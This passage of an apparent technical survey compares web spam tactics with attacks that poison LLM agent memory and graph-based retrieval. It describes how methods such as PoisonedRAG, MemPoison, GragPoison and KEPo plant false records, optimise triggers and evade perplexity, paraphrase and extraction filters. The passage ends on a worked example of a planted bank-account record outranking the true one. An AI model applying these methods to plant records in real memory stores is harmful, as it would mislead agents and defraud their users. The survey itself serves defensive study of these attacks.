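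Each text has two parts. One is a short passage, written by a language model, that supports a false answer. The other is the question itself, included only to get the text retrieved, since nothing matches a question better. This makes the text similar to a doorway page for a single query.

Zou and colleagues tested the parts separately on three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The system retrieved five texts for each question, and PaLM 2 answered it. The table gives the percentage of retrieved texts that were planted, then the percentage of questions to which PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer.

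| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100; 3 | 100; 6 | 100; 2 |
| False passage only | 48; 69 | 99; 100 | 36; 57 |
| Question and false passage | 96; 97 | 100; 99 | 89; 91 |

Adding the question made a large difference on two of the collections but none on HotpotQA, because the false passages there already filled almost every place. A false text on the right subject can be relevant enough to be retrieved without any ranking manipulation.

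Two later attacks target agent memory. AgentPoison (Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, 2024) optimises a trigger, a short string that makes the planted record the closest match for any query containing it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the attack as needing the internals of both the retriever and the language model. According to *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), it also assumes the attacker can write directly to the database. MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025) needs only ordinary conversation with the agent, but it takes a separate text for each target question. Wang and colleagues criticise both attacks for overlooking that many memory systems select and rewrite what they store.

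### When the attacker has to guess

Someone attacking a personal assistant rarely knows what its user will ask. The attack by Pulipaka and colleagues rewords a false memory to bring it closer to expected questions. The attacker needs only a plausible list of these questions, not access to the memory store or the later conversations. A second model rejects any rewording that changes the meaning, and if it rejects them all, the attack keeps the original wording.

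One test used a language model instead of embedding similarity to select relevant memories. Planted memories meant to change an agent's actions had a retrieval rate of 94–98% for tasks near the planted topic and 13–18% for distant ones. This difference shows how much being on topic helps, but the results don't show how much the rewording added.

Half of the test tasks were near the topic, which is probably a larger share than most users would supply. If one task in ten were near it, and the memory were retrieved in 96% of those tasks and 15% of the others, it would be retrieved in about 23% of all tasks. More than half of those retrievals would occur in unrelated tasks, where the models seldom acted on the memory.

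### Records close to everything

An attacker can also match future queries without predicting their topic. *Hub-based memory poisoning*, Root's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, describes an attack that uses hubs, which are regions of the embedding space from which many unrelated queries retrieve records. The attacker knows the type of memory system, its retrieval method, and the conversations it already holds, but not what users will ask. The attack selects conversations close to the hubs, so they are retrieved for a wide range of queries and displace more useful records. Root reports that this lowers the agent's overall performance. The attack resembles dumping because the aim is to match many queries, but the text can be an ordinary conversation.

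The earlier calculation shows why hubs can exist. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and the cosine between two random texts averages ρ. With many texts, the length of their average embedding approaches √ρ. A record whose embedding points in the same direction as that average has an average cosine of √ρ with the texts, compared with ρ for a typical record. If ρ is 0.7, the hub averages 0.84, which may be enough to rank alongside relevant records. If ρ is 0.1, the hub averages 0.32, and a relevant record should easily rank above it.

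Wang and colleagues compared random pairs of texts and found unexpectedly high similarities in some embedding models, including E5 and ANCE, and lower ones in MiniLM and aMPNet. Models with higher similarities tended to be easier to attack with MemPoison. An operator could measure these similarities before choosing a model, although a lower value doesn't make a model safe. Wang and colleagues used MiniLM, one of the models with lower similarities, to illustrate how their own attack works.

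Hubs suit an attacker who wants to make an agent worse in general. They are less useful for a specific goal, such as getting the agent to recommend a certain hotel, because most of the queries that retrieve a hub have nothing to do with hotels.

### MemPoison

Wang and colleagues avoid the guessing by having the attacker create the query. Their planted record contains a harmful claim and a trigger, and is meant to be retrieved only when a later query contains the same trigger. In a shared workspace, the attacker can type the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker can hide it in a web page or email that the user later asks the agent about. Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* mentions a precedent in web spam, a contest to rank first for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that few legitimate pages would contain.

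The record first has to get through the memory software, which may drop the trigger as noise, reword it, or store it separately from the claim. Wang and colleagues therefore use a language model to join the two in a sentence where each depends on the other. They then choose the trigger's tokens to meet three objectives:

- The trigger should look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite a text.
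- Texts that contain the trigger should have embeddings close to one another, so that a query with the trigger lands near the planted record whatever else it is about.
- Those embeddings should be far from the embeddings of ordinary texts, so that normal queries don't retrieve the record and reveal the attack.

The attacker optimises the trigger on a local embedding model, which can differ from the one the target uses. Triggers transferred well between many pairs of the eight models tested, but less well to aMPNet.

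Wang and colleagues tested a personal, a medical and a financial agent, each with 2,000 ordinary records and one planted record. When a question contained the trigger, the agent gave the attacker's response 91–95% of the time with Mem0, 89–90% with A-MEM and 77–83% with LangMem, the memory component of the LangChain software. With Mem0, the planted record ranked first for 94–98% of these questions. The attack changed accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly.

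Each of the three objectives raised the success rate. For the personal agent with Mem0, the full method succeeded 95% of the time. The rate fell to 75% without the separation from ordinary texts, 68% without the resemblance to a name, and 54% without the closeness between texts that contain the trigger. Without the joining sentence, it fell to zero.

MemPoison's planted record still ranked first more than 95% of the time as the number of ordinary records rose from 1,000 to 7,000. MemoryDojo's planted texts were retrieved much less often after a long history, because other records covered the same subjects, whereas almost nothing else is close to a MemPoison trigger. However, the MemPoison attack does nothing until the trigger appears. Its success rates count only questions that contain the trigger, so they don't account for how likely it is to appear.

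### Statistical content analysis

Search engines responded to stuffed pages by looking for text with unusual statistics. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, took a random sample of 17,168 English pages from a crawl by Microsoft's MSN Search and judged each by hand. They labelled 2,364 of them, or 13.8%, as spam. They then looked for features that differed between spam and other pages:

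- Length: pages with more words were more often spam, and titles of 24 words or more were more likely to belong to spam pages than not.
- Word length: every sampled page with an average word length of 10 letters was spam, often because spammers ran words together to catch queries typed without spaces.
- Compressibility: repeated text compresses well, and 70% of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less were spam.
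- Common words: pages with an unusually small share of the 200 most common words were more often spam, which suggests that some spammers drew words at random from a dictionary.
- Likelihood of word sequences: spam was more frequent among pages made of very common three-word sequences, which suggests repetition, and among those made of very rare ones, which suggests random text.

They also measured the share of words in links and the share of each page's code that was visible text. The best single feature, compressibility, caught only 27.9% of the spam and misclassified 12% of all pages. A combination of ten decision trees, trained on all the features, caught 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages (1.3%).

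Ntoulas and colleagues expected spammers to adapt, for instance by adding common words to meaningless text. They argued that imperfect detection would be enough if it made effective spam more expensive to produce than genuine content.

Even an equally accurate classifier for memory would raise mostly false alarms, because planted records would be much rarer than web spam. With one planted record among 2,000 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.3% would flag about 27 honest records. Some of the features also need more text than a record contains. The median page in the crawl had 281 words, while a record may be a single sentence. Very short pages often grew when compressed, so compressibility is of little use for a text of that size.

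### Why perplexity and paraphrase filters miss fluent text

The likelihood of word sequences has a modern successor in perplexity. Ntoulas and colleagues calculated, for each page, the average of

$$-\log P(\text{word} \mid \text{the words just before it})$$

from counts of short sequences. Perplexity is the exponential of the same kind of average, but a language model supplies the probabilities and can take all the earlier text into account. Random text has high perplexity. The passages that Zhong and colleagues produced were easy to spot this way, and the small language model GPT-2 separated them almost perfectly from genuine ones.

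Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 to screen records before storage and discarded any with a perplexity above a set limit. The table gives the percentage success rate of each attack and the agent's percentage accuracy on ordinary questions during the MemPoison attack.

| Perplexity limit | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison | Accuracy under MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 4 | 40 | 71 |
| 100 | 0 | 8 | 66 | 78 |
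| 150 | 17 | 28 | 87 | 85 |
| 200 | 39 | 36 | 88 | 86 |

The filter's strictest limit more than halved MemPoison's success rate, but the attack still worked 40% of the time. That limit also discarded enough legitimate records to cut accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with the loosest limit.

Paraphrasing is meant to break attacks that depend on exact wording. Wang and colleagues had a language model reword every record before storage and every query before retrieval. This reduced AgentPoison's success rate to zero, but MINJA still succeeded 27–30% of the time and MemPoison 77–89%, depending on which model did the rewording. MemPoison's trigger survived because it looked like a name, which a good paraphrase keeps. Zou and colleagues also found both kinds of filter insufficient against PoisonedRAG.

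Both defences look for the damage that attackers do to a text when they raise its score by keyword stuffing or token-by-token optimisation. The rewordings in *Hidden in Memory* should show much less of this damage, since they are normal sentences about a user, written by a language model. A paraphrase that preserves their meaning will also preserve most of their similarity to the expected questions. Fluent text is also easy to produce. Zou and colleagues needed about two GPT-4 queries, on average, to write each false passage.

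### Whether extraction works as a filter

Mem0 stores only what a language model extracts from a session, and this step stopped most of the older attacks that Wang and colleagues tried. The next table gives ranges across the three agents, in per cent. An attack counts as stored only if its claim reaches memory, along with its trigger if it uses one. In the last column, the system stored every text word for word.

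| Attack | Stored by Mem0 | Success with Mem0 | Success with verbatim storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful claim without a trigger | 97–100 | 0 | 0 |
| MemPoison's trigger placed next to the claim | 49–58 | 0 | 48–91 |
| AgentPoison | 1–57 | 0–2 | 43–72 |
| MINJA | 17–53 | 3–14 | 6–45 |
| MemPoison | 94–98 | 91–95 | 92–99 |

Extraction filters out the second attack better than its storage rate suggests. Mem0 kept both the trigger and the claim about half the time, but it tended to store them in separate records, so a query containing the trigger retrieved the trigger's record without the claim.

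The first row is less encouraging, because Mem0 stored almost every harmful claim that came without a trigger. The claims didn't affect answers to the test questions, presumably because nothing connected the two, but a claim worded to match a user's likely requests wouldn't need a trigger. Extraction removed text that looked odd or out of place but usually kept the harmful content. This is understandable, since the step selects what may be useful later, and a false preference looks as useful as a true one.

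Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared assistants that write their own memories with assistants that leave this to a separate model. With DeepSeek-V4, using a separate model cut the storage rate of a crude attack, a fake user review, from 79.0% to 5.4%, but cut the rate for their optimised attack only from 96.2% to 86.4%. The effect also depends on the assistant, since with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate for the optimised attack fell further, from 64.2% to 13.6%.

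The model that selects what to store can matter more than the extraction step itself. Wang and colleagues also tried MemPoison on HERMES, where the agent's own model writes the memory. Claude Opus 4.6 stored the planted text in 20% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 12%. When separate memory software wrote the memory and the same model only answered questions, the attack succeeded in 88% of attempts. On HERMES, GPT-5.4 stored the text in 83% of attempts, and three other models stored it and acted on it every time.

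## Authority: link farms on the web and in graph-based memory

Unlike relevance, which depends on a record's own words, authority depends on the other items that link to the record. An attacker who wants to raise a record's authority must create more items that link to it or get links from items that other people wrote. Web spammers did both, and the PageRank formula shows how much each tactic raised a page's score.

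### How far a link farm raises a score

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina analyse a farm with one target page and *k* boosting pages. Each boosting page links only to the target, which links back to all of them. The target may also have links from other people's pages, such as an unmoderated bulletin board where the spammer posted its address. Let *L* be the score that these outside pages pass to the target, before damping. If *t* is the target's score and *b* the score of each boosting page, then

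$$b = \frac{c\,t}{k} + \frac{1-c}{N}, \qquad t = c\,(kb + L) + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$t = \frac{1}{1-c^2}\left[cL + \frac{(1-c)(ck+1)}{N}\right]$$

With *c* = 0.85, 100 boosting pages and no outside links, this comes to 86/(1.85*N*), or about 46.5/*N*. The average page scores about 1/*N*, so the target scores about 46.5 times the average. It scores about 310 times as much as a page with no incoming links, which gets 0.15/*N* from the random jumps.

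The farm's 101 pages together have a score of 101/*N*, exactly the average for that many pages. The links concentrate nearly half of this total on the target, leaving each boosting page with about 0.545/*N*. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target more.

A paper by Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Carlos Castillo and Vicente López in the *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (Davison, 2005) provides a check on the formula. In their simpler farm, the target doesn't link back to the boosting pages. Their formula gives the target 12.9/*N* with 100 boosting pages. Adding the return links multiplies this by 1/(1 − *c*²), or about 3.6, which gives 46.5/*N* again.

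They also calculate how much a group of pages can gain by linking to one another. If the pages start with no incoming links and link only to pages outside the group, their total score can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*), or about 6.7. The farm's 101 pages match this too, since without links among them their total would be 15.15/*N*. Groups that already have many incoming links gain less, so collusion helps obscure pages most.

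Two spammers can both raise their targets' scores by working together. Suppose each has a farm of 100 boosting pages, and the two targets link only to each other instead of back to their own boosting pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's formula then gives each target a score of 86/*N* instead of 46.5/*N*, because no score goes from the targets back to the boosting pages, which don't need to rank.

A link from outside the farm can raise the target's score as much as many extra boosting pages. In the formula, an inflow of *L* has the same effect as *LN*/(1 − *c*) of them. A link from an average page with no other outgoing links is therefore worth about 6.7 boosting pages, and a link from a page with 100 times the average score and ten outgoing links is worth about 67.

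This helps explain comment spam. In the same proceedings, Mishne, Carmel and Lempel describe spammers who wrote programs to post links in the comments on other people's blogs instead of building farms. Many blogs ranked well and passed some of their score to the pages they linked to. In response, Google, Yahoo and MSN Search agreed on a "nofollow" label, which tells a search engine not to count a link as an endorsement.

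### Memories with and without links

Most agent memories have no links between records, so an attacker can't build a link farm in them. Mem0, for example, scores each fact separately. An attacker who plants a hundred facts there has a hundred chances of matching a request, but none of the facts raises another's authority.

A few designs have links between records. A-MEM follows links from note to note, and Memora follows them from facts to episodes, so either can retrieve a record that the search did not find. Neither computes an authority score from the links.

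HippoRAG, a memory design that Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closer to web search. Like Graphiti, it keeps a graph whose nodes are entities and whose edges are the relations between them. HippoRAG finds a query's entities in the graph and runs personalised PageRank, with random jumps that land on those entities. It then ranks passages by the scores of the entities they mention. Its default damping factor is 0.5, compared with 0.85 on the web, so on average half the steps are jumps back to the query's entities.

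### When jumps land only on the query's entities

Under personalised PageRank, a farm that contains none of the query's entities gets nothing from the random jumps. The terms with (1 − *c*)/*N* drop out of both equations, which leaves

$$b = \frac{c\,t}{k}, \qquad t = \frac{cL}{1-c^2}$$

The target's score no longer depends on *k*, the number of boosting pages, so a farm with one boosting node does as well as a farm with a hundred. If *L* is zero, the target's score is zero. The farm can only multiply the score that flows in from outside, by 3.6 if *c* is 0.85 and by 1.33 if *c* is 0.5. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina remove the jumps in the same way to find farms on the web, which is the idea behind spam mass. Applying the result to memory goes beyond their paper, and the argument here and in the next table rests on algebra, not on an experiment.

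The attacker must therefore get links from the query's entities. On the web, the owner of a chosen page would have to add the link. In a graph built from text, the attacker can write a sentence that mentions both Lyon and a particular hotel, and the extraction step may add an edge between them. HippoRAG passes score along edges in both directions, so a query about Lyon would then give the hotel some score. This is like posting a link in a blog comment, except that the link comes from the entity itself.

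A small example shows what kind of farm would then be useful. Suppose Lyon is the only entity in the query, and each of its genuine neighbours in the graph has no other links. The attacker adds a target entity linked to Lyon, along with *m* supporting entities linked to the target. If the supporting entities have no other links, the target's score relative to that of a genuine neighbour is

$$\frac{1}{1 - c^2\,\frac{m}{m+1}}$$

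If each supporting entity is also linked to Lyon, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1 + \frac{cm}{2}}{1 - c^2\,\frac{m}{2(m+1)}}$$

| Supporting entities | *c* = 0.5, linked to target only | *c* = 0.5, linked to Lyon too | *c* = 0.85, linked to target only | *c* = 0.85, linked to Lyon too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 29.7 | 3.5 | 67.7 |

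The ordinary farm's effect levels off almost at once. The effect of the farm that keeps mentioning Lyon continues to grow, because each supporting entity receives a share of Lyon's score and passes half of its own score to the target. Personalised PageRank therefore stops farms that are separate from the query's entities, but not farms whose text keeps mentioning them.

In real graphs, genuine neighbours have links of their own, and an entity that occurs in many records divides its score among more neighbours. A high-scoring entity also raises the score of every passage that mentions it, including genuine ones. In the newer HippoRAG 2, some of the jumps can land on passages that resemble the query, so a planted passage can get some score without links from the query's entities.

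An operator could copy the "nofollow" label. Text from an unknown sender could still add entities and edges to the graph, but those edges would pass on no score. The drawback is that much of what an assistant usefully learns about a hotel or a flight comes from such text. Mishne and colleagues report a similar objection from bloggers, who feared the label would harm the links between blogs.

### Attacks on document graphs

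Most of the experimental evidence comes from graphs built from document collections. GraphRAG, a Microsoft design, uses a language model to extract entities and relations from the documents. It then divides the resulting graph into groups called communities and writes a summary of each. Local search finds entities close to the query and collects their relations, while global search uses the community summaries.

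*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GraphRAG against PoisonedRAG, an attack that pairs the expected question with a false answer. The test questions needed facts from several places. For example, how to counter a piece of malware depends on the technique it uses. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each attack succeeded, and includes the paper's own attack, GragPoison.

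| Questions | PoisonedRAG on plain RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4 | 57.6 | 89.2 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 76.1 |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 58.9 | 75.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4 | 68.4 | 96.4 |

Liang and colleagues give two reasons for PoisonedRAG's weaker results. The first is the extraction step, where the language model may leave out the false claim. If it sees the true and false versions together, it tends to describe the entity correctly. The second is authority, because GraphRAG ranks relations partly by degree, which is how many links the entities at each end have. An entity that appears only in the planted text has few links, so its relations rank below those of established entities.

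GragPoison is designed to get around both obstacles. It targets a relation that several questions depend on, such as the one between the malware and its technique, and plants a competing relation with an invented explanation of why the old one no longer holds. It also adds supporting entities and links them to both ends of the planted relation, which raises the degree of the planted entity and makes its community look more relevant. The same arrangement does best in the Lyon example, where the supporting entities link to both the target and the query's entity.

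In a test where the attacker knew the graph behind each question, going from no supporting relations to three raised the attack's success rate by 40–60%, while going from five to ten added only about 1%. The planted relation only has to rank high enough for GraphRAG to include it in the model's input, whereas a web farm's target keeps gaining as the farm grows.

Because one planted relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, GragPoison also needed 16–32% less text per question than PoisonedRAG. This advantage depends on the attacker finding questions that share a relation. The success rates for both attacks may be somewhat too high, because the measure for untargeted attacks counts any wrong answer, including wrong answers GraphRAG would have given without the attack.

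### Changing a few words

An attacker may be able to edit a source the system already uses, such as a Wikipedia article. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks of this kind in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*.

The first attack targets particular questions. It looks for a community in which the target entity is central and the summary is short, so that a small change will have a large effect. It then scores the passages behind that entity and its neighbours. Half the weight goes to PageRank, an authority score, calculated within this small part of the graph, and the rest goes to the passage's tone and its similarity to the question. A language model then rewrites the passages with the highest scores.

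The attack succeeded on about 91% of questions on average, compared with 70% for PoisonedRAG. Rewriting one passage was enough for 56% of questions, and rewriting three was enough for 91%. Wen and colleagues changed an average of 0.16% to 0.81% of the text, depending on the document. In the smallest case, they changed 48 of 94,496 words, or less than 0.06%. They used only three documents, with 20 to 30 questions for each.

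The second attack lowers the quality of the whole graph. It makes pronouns and other references slightly vaguer, so the extraction step no longer recognises that two passages are about the same entity. One well-connected entity may then become several with fewer links each, which lowers their ranking. Changing 60 of 134,072 words reduced the share of questions GraphRAG answered correctly from 95% to 50%. An attack that replaced words with synonyms reduced it only to 85%.

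The damage to the graph itself is harder to judge. After Wen and colleagues changed 32 words of *The Little Prince*, the new GraphRAG graph contained 58% of the old nodes and 35% of the old edges. That is a surprisingly large change for 32 words, and some of it may have nothing to do with the attack. Language models don't always extract the same entities from the same text, and the comparison doesn't include a second graph built from the unedited text.

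For agent memory, the first attack suits shared documents and web pages that the agent has not yet read. Editing them later doesn't change what the agent has already stored, unless the agent reads them again. The attacker also needs the source text to work out which passages matter, and rarely has the source text for a user's private memory.

### KEPo

*KEPo* (Knowledge Evolution Poison; Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs less knowledge. The attacker can't see the documents or the graph, but can add text to sources the system will read and can ask the system questions.

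The attacker first asks the target question and notes the correct answer. A language model then writes a false history that starts with an invented earlier situation, moves to the true answer, and ends with the false answer as the latest development. It also invents authoritative sources. Because the text includes the true answer, the extraction step should connect the false claim to entities already in the graph. The order of events also makes the model more likely to treat the false claim as an update.

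Chen and colleagues justify the design with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text *Y* is after a text *X*:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Here |*Y*| is the number of tokens in *Y*. Chen and colleagues argue that the false history is less surprising than the bare false claim, so it should fit into the graph better. But some of the drop in perplexity comes from averaging over a longer text. For example, a false claim of 20 tokens with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ has a perplexity of 100. Adding 20 tokens of equally improbable history before it lowers the perplexity of the whole to about 10 if the claim is nearly certain given the history, as they assume. A lower perplexity therefore doesn't show that the story is more believable.

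Their experiments are better evidence. In one test on LightRAG, a lighter design similar to GraphRAG, the full attack succeeded on 63.3% of questions with local search. Removing either half of the history reduced this to about 46%, and removing both reduced it to 36.6%.

The main comparison covers questions about stories and medicine as well as the MuSiQue questions. An attack succeeds only if GPT-4o judges that the system gave the attacker's chosen answer. The table gives average success rates in per cent. CorruptRAG refines PoisonedRAG, and the last column shows results for a version of KEPo that links the texts planted for different questions to one another.

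| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo | KEPo, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 61.7 | 62.8 |

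The attacks are almost equally effective on plain RAG. On the graph systems, KEPo does best on average and the older attacks lose much of their effect. Global search is the hardest to attack because a short planted text has little influence on the summary of a whole community.

The comparison may be unfair to GragPoison. Chen and colleagues had to write their own version and used one planted text per question, whereas Liang and colleagues normally used three versions of the planted relation and five supporting entities.

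The linked version of KEPo resembles the alliance between two web spammers. It finds the entity with the most links in each planted text and invents relations between these entities. The gain is only 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points on the graph systems, while the web alliance in the earlier example nearly doubled both targets' scores. Links to genuine entities seem to matter more than links among planted ones, as the algebra for personalised PageRank also predicts. The results for HippoRAG 2 are consistent with this but don't test it directly, because the system's extraction step and other signals also affect them.

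For the medical questions on LightRAG, KEPo's planted text was the top result of local search only 4.9% of the time but in the top ten 69.1% of the time, and the attack succeeded on 57.4% of these questions. Three standard defences (rewording the query, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out suspicious passages) each lowered the success rate on GraphRAG by less than one percentage point. This isn't surprising, because the planted text contains no instructions and reads like an ordinary account of how knowledge changed.

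### Poisoned episodes behind harmless facts

In Memora, an attacker can benefit from a link without building one. In the MemoryDojo search described earlier, a harmless fact led to a poisoned episode, which is an example of what Yang and colleagues call indirect retrieval.

It can happen when one session includes both a real task and an attacker's message. When a later request matches a harmless fact about the task, that fact leads to an episode that also contains the message. The message itself doesn't need to match the request. On the web, the nearest equivalent is a spam comment under a popular article, which readers see because they came for the article.

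MemoryDojo's retrieval rates don't show how often this happens, because they combine direct results with records that arrived through links. Memora and A-MEM, which both follow links, returned planted text more often than the other three systems when memory held a long history. But both can also return much of a session's original text, which would also raise their rates. Separating the two effects would require running the same tests with link-following switched off.

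An operator can reduce the risk by returning only the part of the episode that supports the fact, or by scoring the episode's text against the request before including it. Either method would lose some of the context that following the link is meant to provide.

### Detecting farms by their shape

Search engines looked for farms in the pattern of links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe several methods. One is to look for unusually large numbers of pages with exactly the same number of links, since programs generate many farms. Another is to compare the total score of a group of pages with the score it receives from outside. A ratio near 1/(1 − *c*), about 6.7, means that almost none of the group's score flows to other pages. But blogs that often cite one another can also have a high ratio, and a spammer can make a farm less regular by accepting a lower score.

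SpamRank, by Benczúr and colleagues, examines a page's supporters, meaning the pages that contribute to its score. A legitimate page should have supporters with a wide range of scores, in roughly the same proportions as on the web as a whole. The target of a link farm tends to have many supporters with low or nearly equal scores. In tests on 31 million pages from the German part of the web, the method also penalised a site with good content because its operators had spread it over many domain names.

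Zhou and Pei (2009), in *Link Spam Target Detection Using Page Farms*, use a method that needs only the pages near the target. They look for the smallest set of pages *U* that accounts for a given share of page *p*'s score:

$$\text{Cont}(U,p) = \frac{\text{PR}(p) \text{ when only pages in } U \text{ keep their outgoing links}}{\text{PR}(p) \text{ in the full graph}}$$

Finding the smallest set exactly is computationally hard, so the method builds an approximate one step by step from nearby pages. It then measures how close the set comes to giving the target the highest score possible for a set of its size. Making a farm irregular enough to evade this test lowers the score it gives the target. On a public collection of labelled web spam, the method was more accurate than SpamRank and spam mass.

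These methods should work less well on memory graphs, which are small and have few links. The graphs that Wen and colleagues built from long documents had 104 to 436 nodes and about one edge per node, so the average entity had about two links. With only two supporters, a pattern in their scores means little. An entity with five planted supporters, about as many as GragPoison needs, wouldn't stand out either, since the main entities in any document have at least that many links.

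Sparse graphs also split into disconnected pieces. The graph that LightRAG built from an article on the Russo-Ukrainian War has 436 nodes and 388 edges, so it must have at least 48 such pieces. Each piece keeps all of its score, so a test for groups that do this would flag every piece.

Honest records can also have the shape of a link farm. When a user plans a first trip to Lyon, the memory gains a hotel, a restaurant and a train booking within a day or so, all linked to Lyon and to little else. The user's own node fits the pattern even better, because almost everything in a personal memory links to it. Similarly, when Baeza-Yates and colleagues added links among 242 Spanish websites that an agency had certified for quality, the average site moved from the top 23% of the ranking to the top 1%. The added links gave these sites the advantage of a link farm, although their content was good.

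Knowing which text created each edge would help. If a single email created the entry for a hotel and all five entities that support it, those entities shouldn't count as five independent reasons to rank the hotel highly. But a genuine itinerary may also arrive in a single email, so the operator still has to decide how far to trust the sender.

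## Freshness: false dates and the preference for newer records

A new page has had little time to gather links, so ranking by authority alone would put it below older pages even when it has the only up-to-date news. Search engines therefore favour new pages for some queries. Many memory systems favour newer records too, because people move house, change jobs and cancel bookings. This preference also helps attackers, since a planted record is often among the newest in the store.

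### Four times

Suppose the user's sister moves from Lyon to Marseille on 1 March. On 8 March she sends an email saying she moved a week ago. The agent reads it on 10 March and stores a record, which a search retrieves on 20 March.

| Time | In the example | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| When the event happened | 1 March | The event itself |
| When the text says it happened | 1 March | The author |
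| When the system first saw the text | 10 March | The system's clock |
| When the system last used the record | 20 March | Later searches |

The first two dates agree only because the sister is honest and accurate. An attacker can write any date in the text. The attacker can't set the system's clock, but can choose when to send the email. The date at the top of a web article is also the author's claim, although it refers to publication rather than an event.

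Database theory similarly distinguishes valid time, when a fact is true in the world, from transaction time, when the database records it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) applies this distinction to agent memory. Traditional databases get their facts from trusted applications, as *LEDGER* (2026) points out, but agent memory gets them from a language model. That model often works from text written by strangers, so a stored valid time may be only a stranger's claim.

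A system can use different timestamps for different purposes. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a memory design for agents, bases its recency score on when a fact was last used, so that old but useful facts aren't penalized for their age. It uses the time a fact entered the store to find stale facts that no search has ever retrieved.

### When search engines favour new pages

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Time is of the Essence*, describe recency-sensitive queries, such as a search about an earthquake that has just happened. Users making these queries expect pages that are on topic and fresh. They argue that failures are worse for such queries because the index may not contain a single relevant page yet, and a person who needs the information now is less willing to try another search.

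Their solution was to use Twitter posts to find and rank new pages, but this brought in a lot of spam. Five hours of posts contained 1,069,309 web addresses. They discarded any address that only one user had posted or that the same user had posted more than twice, which left 63,184, or 5.9%.

A Yahoo patent, *Incorporating recency in network search using machine learning* (Dong, Chang and colleagues, 2014), describes a search engine that uses freshness only for the queries that need it. The engine compares each query with statistical models of search activity in the current period and in earlier ones. If the query fits the current period much better, the engine uses a ranking model trained on signals such as the page's timestamp, the time when the engine discovered a link to it, and recent bursts of clicks. For all other queries it uses a model trained without these signals, so a false date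 can't help a page rank for a query like "boiling point of water".

*Information retrieval based on historical data* (2005), a Google patent application, describes a way to learn the same thing from users. If people who enter a certain query often skip an older page and click a newer one below it, the engine can give freshness more weight for that query. If they prefer the older page, it can do the opposite.

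### False dates on the web

Publishers can make an article look new by changing only its date. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Faking Article Dates Is An Old Trick* (2017) describes a complaint that the magazine Fast Company was marking old articles as written that day. The site had reported a similar practice at the BBC and USA Today in 2013. John Mueller of Google called the Fast Company practice "an old trick", and the site's reporter doubted that it had helped the magazine's pages rank higher.

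Google (2019) told publishers that they can give a substantially changed article a new date, but should not "artificially freshen a story" without adding significant information or having some other compelling reason. It also told them not to publish a slightly changed copy, delete the original and redirect readers to the copy. According to its current documentation, Google estimates the date shown in search results from several factors because any one of them can be wrong. Google can stop showing dates for a site that fakes them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Date Bylines In Search Results Snippets Penalty* (2017).

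The patent application describes evidence that is harder for a publisher to fake. A page's inception date can be the day when the engine first crawled the page or first found a link to it. To measure real change, the engine considers how often the content changes and by how much, giving little or no weight to advertisements, navigation menus and date tags. It doesn't need to keep every old version. It can store a similarity hash, a short code computed from the text, and treat a change in the code as a sign that the text has changed a lot. An article with a new date and the same text would then count as unchanged. (A patent application shows what Google's engineers considered, not what the search engine actually does.)

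A web page's first-seen date can make it look newer than it is. A crawler may find a page long after it was published, and an old article at a new address looks new unless the search engine recognises the copy. This may be one reason Google has a rule against replacing an article with a slightly changed copy.

### A new record against an old one

The scoring rule in *Generative Agents* does not use dates written in a record's text. Its recency term depends on when the system last retrieved the record. For a new record, the term presumably counts from creation, so an attacker's record would start at the maximum recency score of 1 without needing a false date.

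Suppose an agent pays the user's rent once a month. Its memory holds a true record of the landlord's bank account, and the agent last retrieved that record 30 days ago. An attacker's email has just added a false record of a new account. After 720 hours, the true record's recency is 0.995⁷²⁰, or about 0.03. All terms in the table are already scaled, and the three weights are equal.

| Record | Relevance | Importance | Recency | Score |
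|---|---|---|---|---|
| True account, unused for 30 days | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 1.58 |
| Planted account, new | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.20 |

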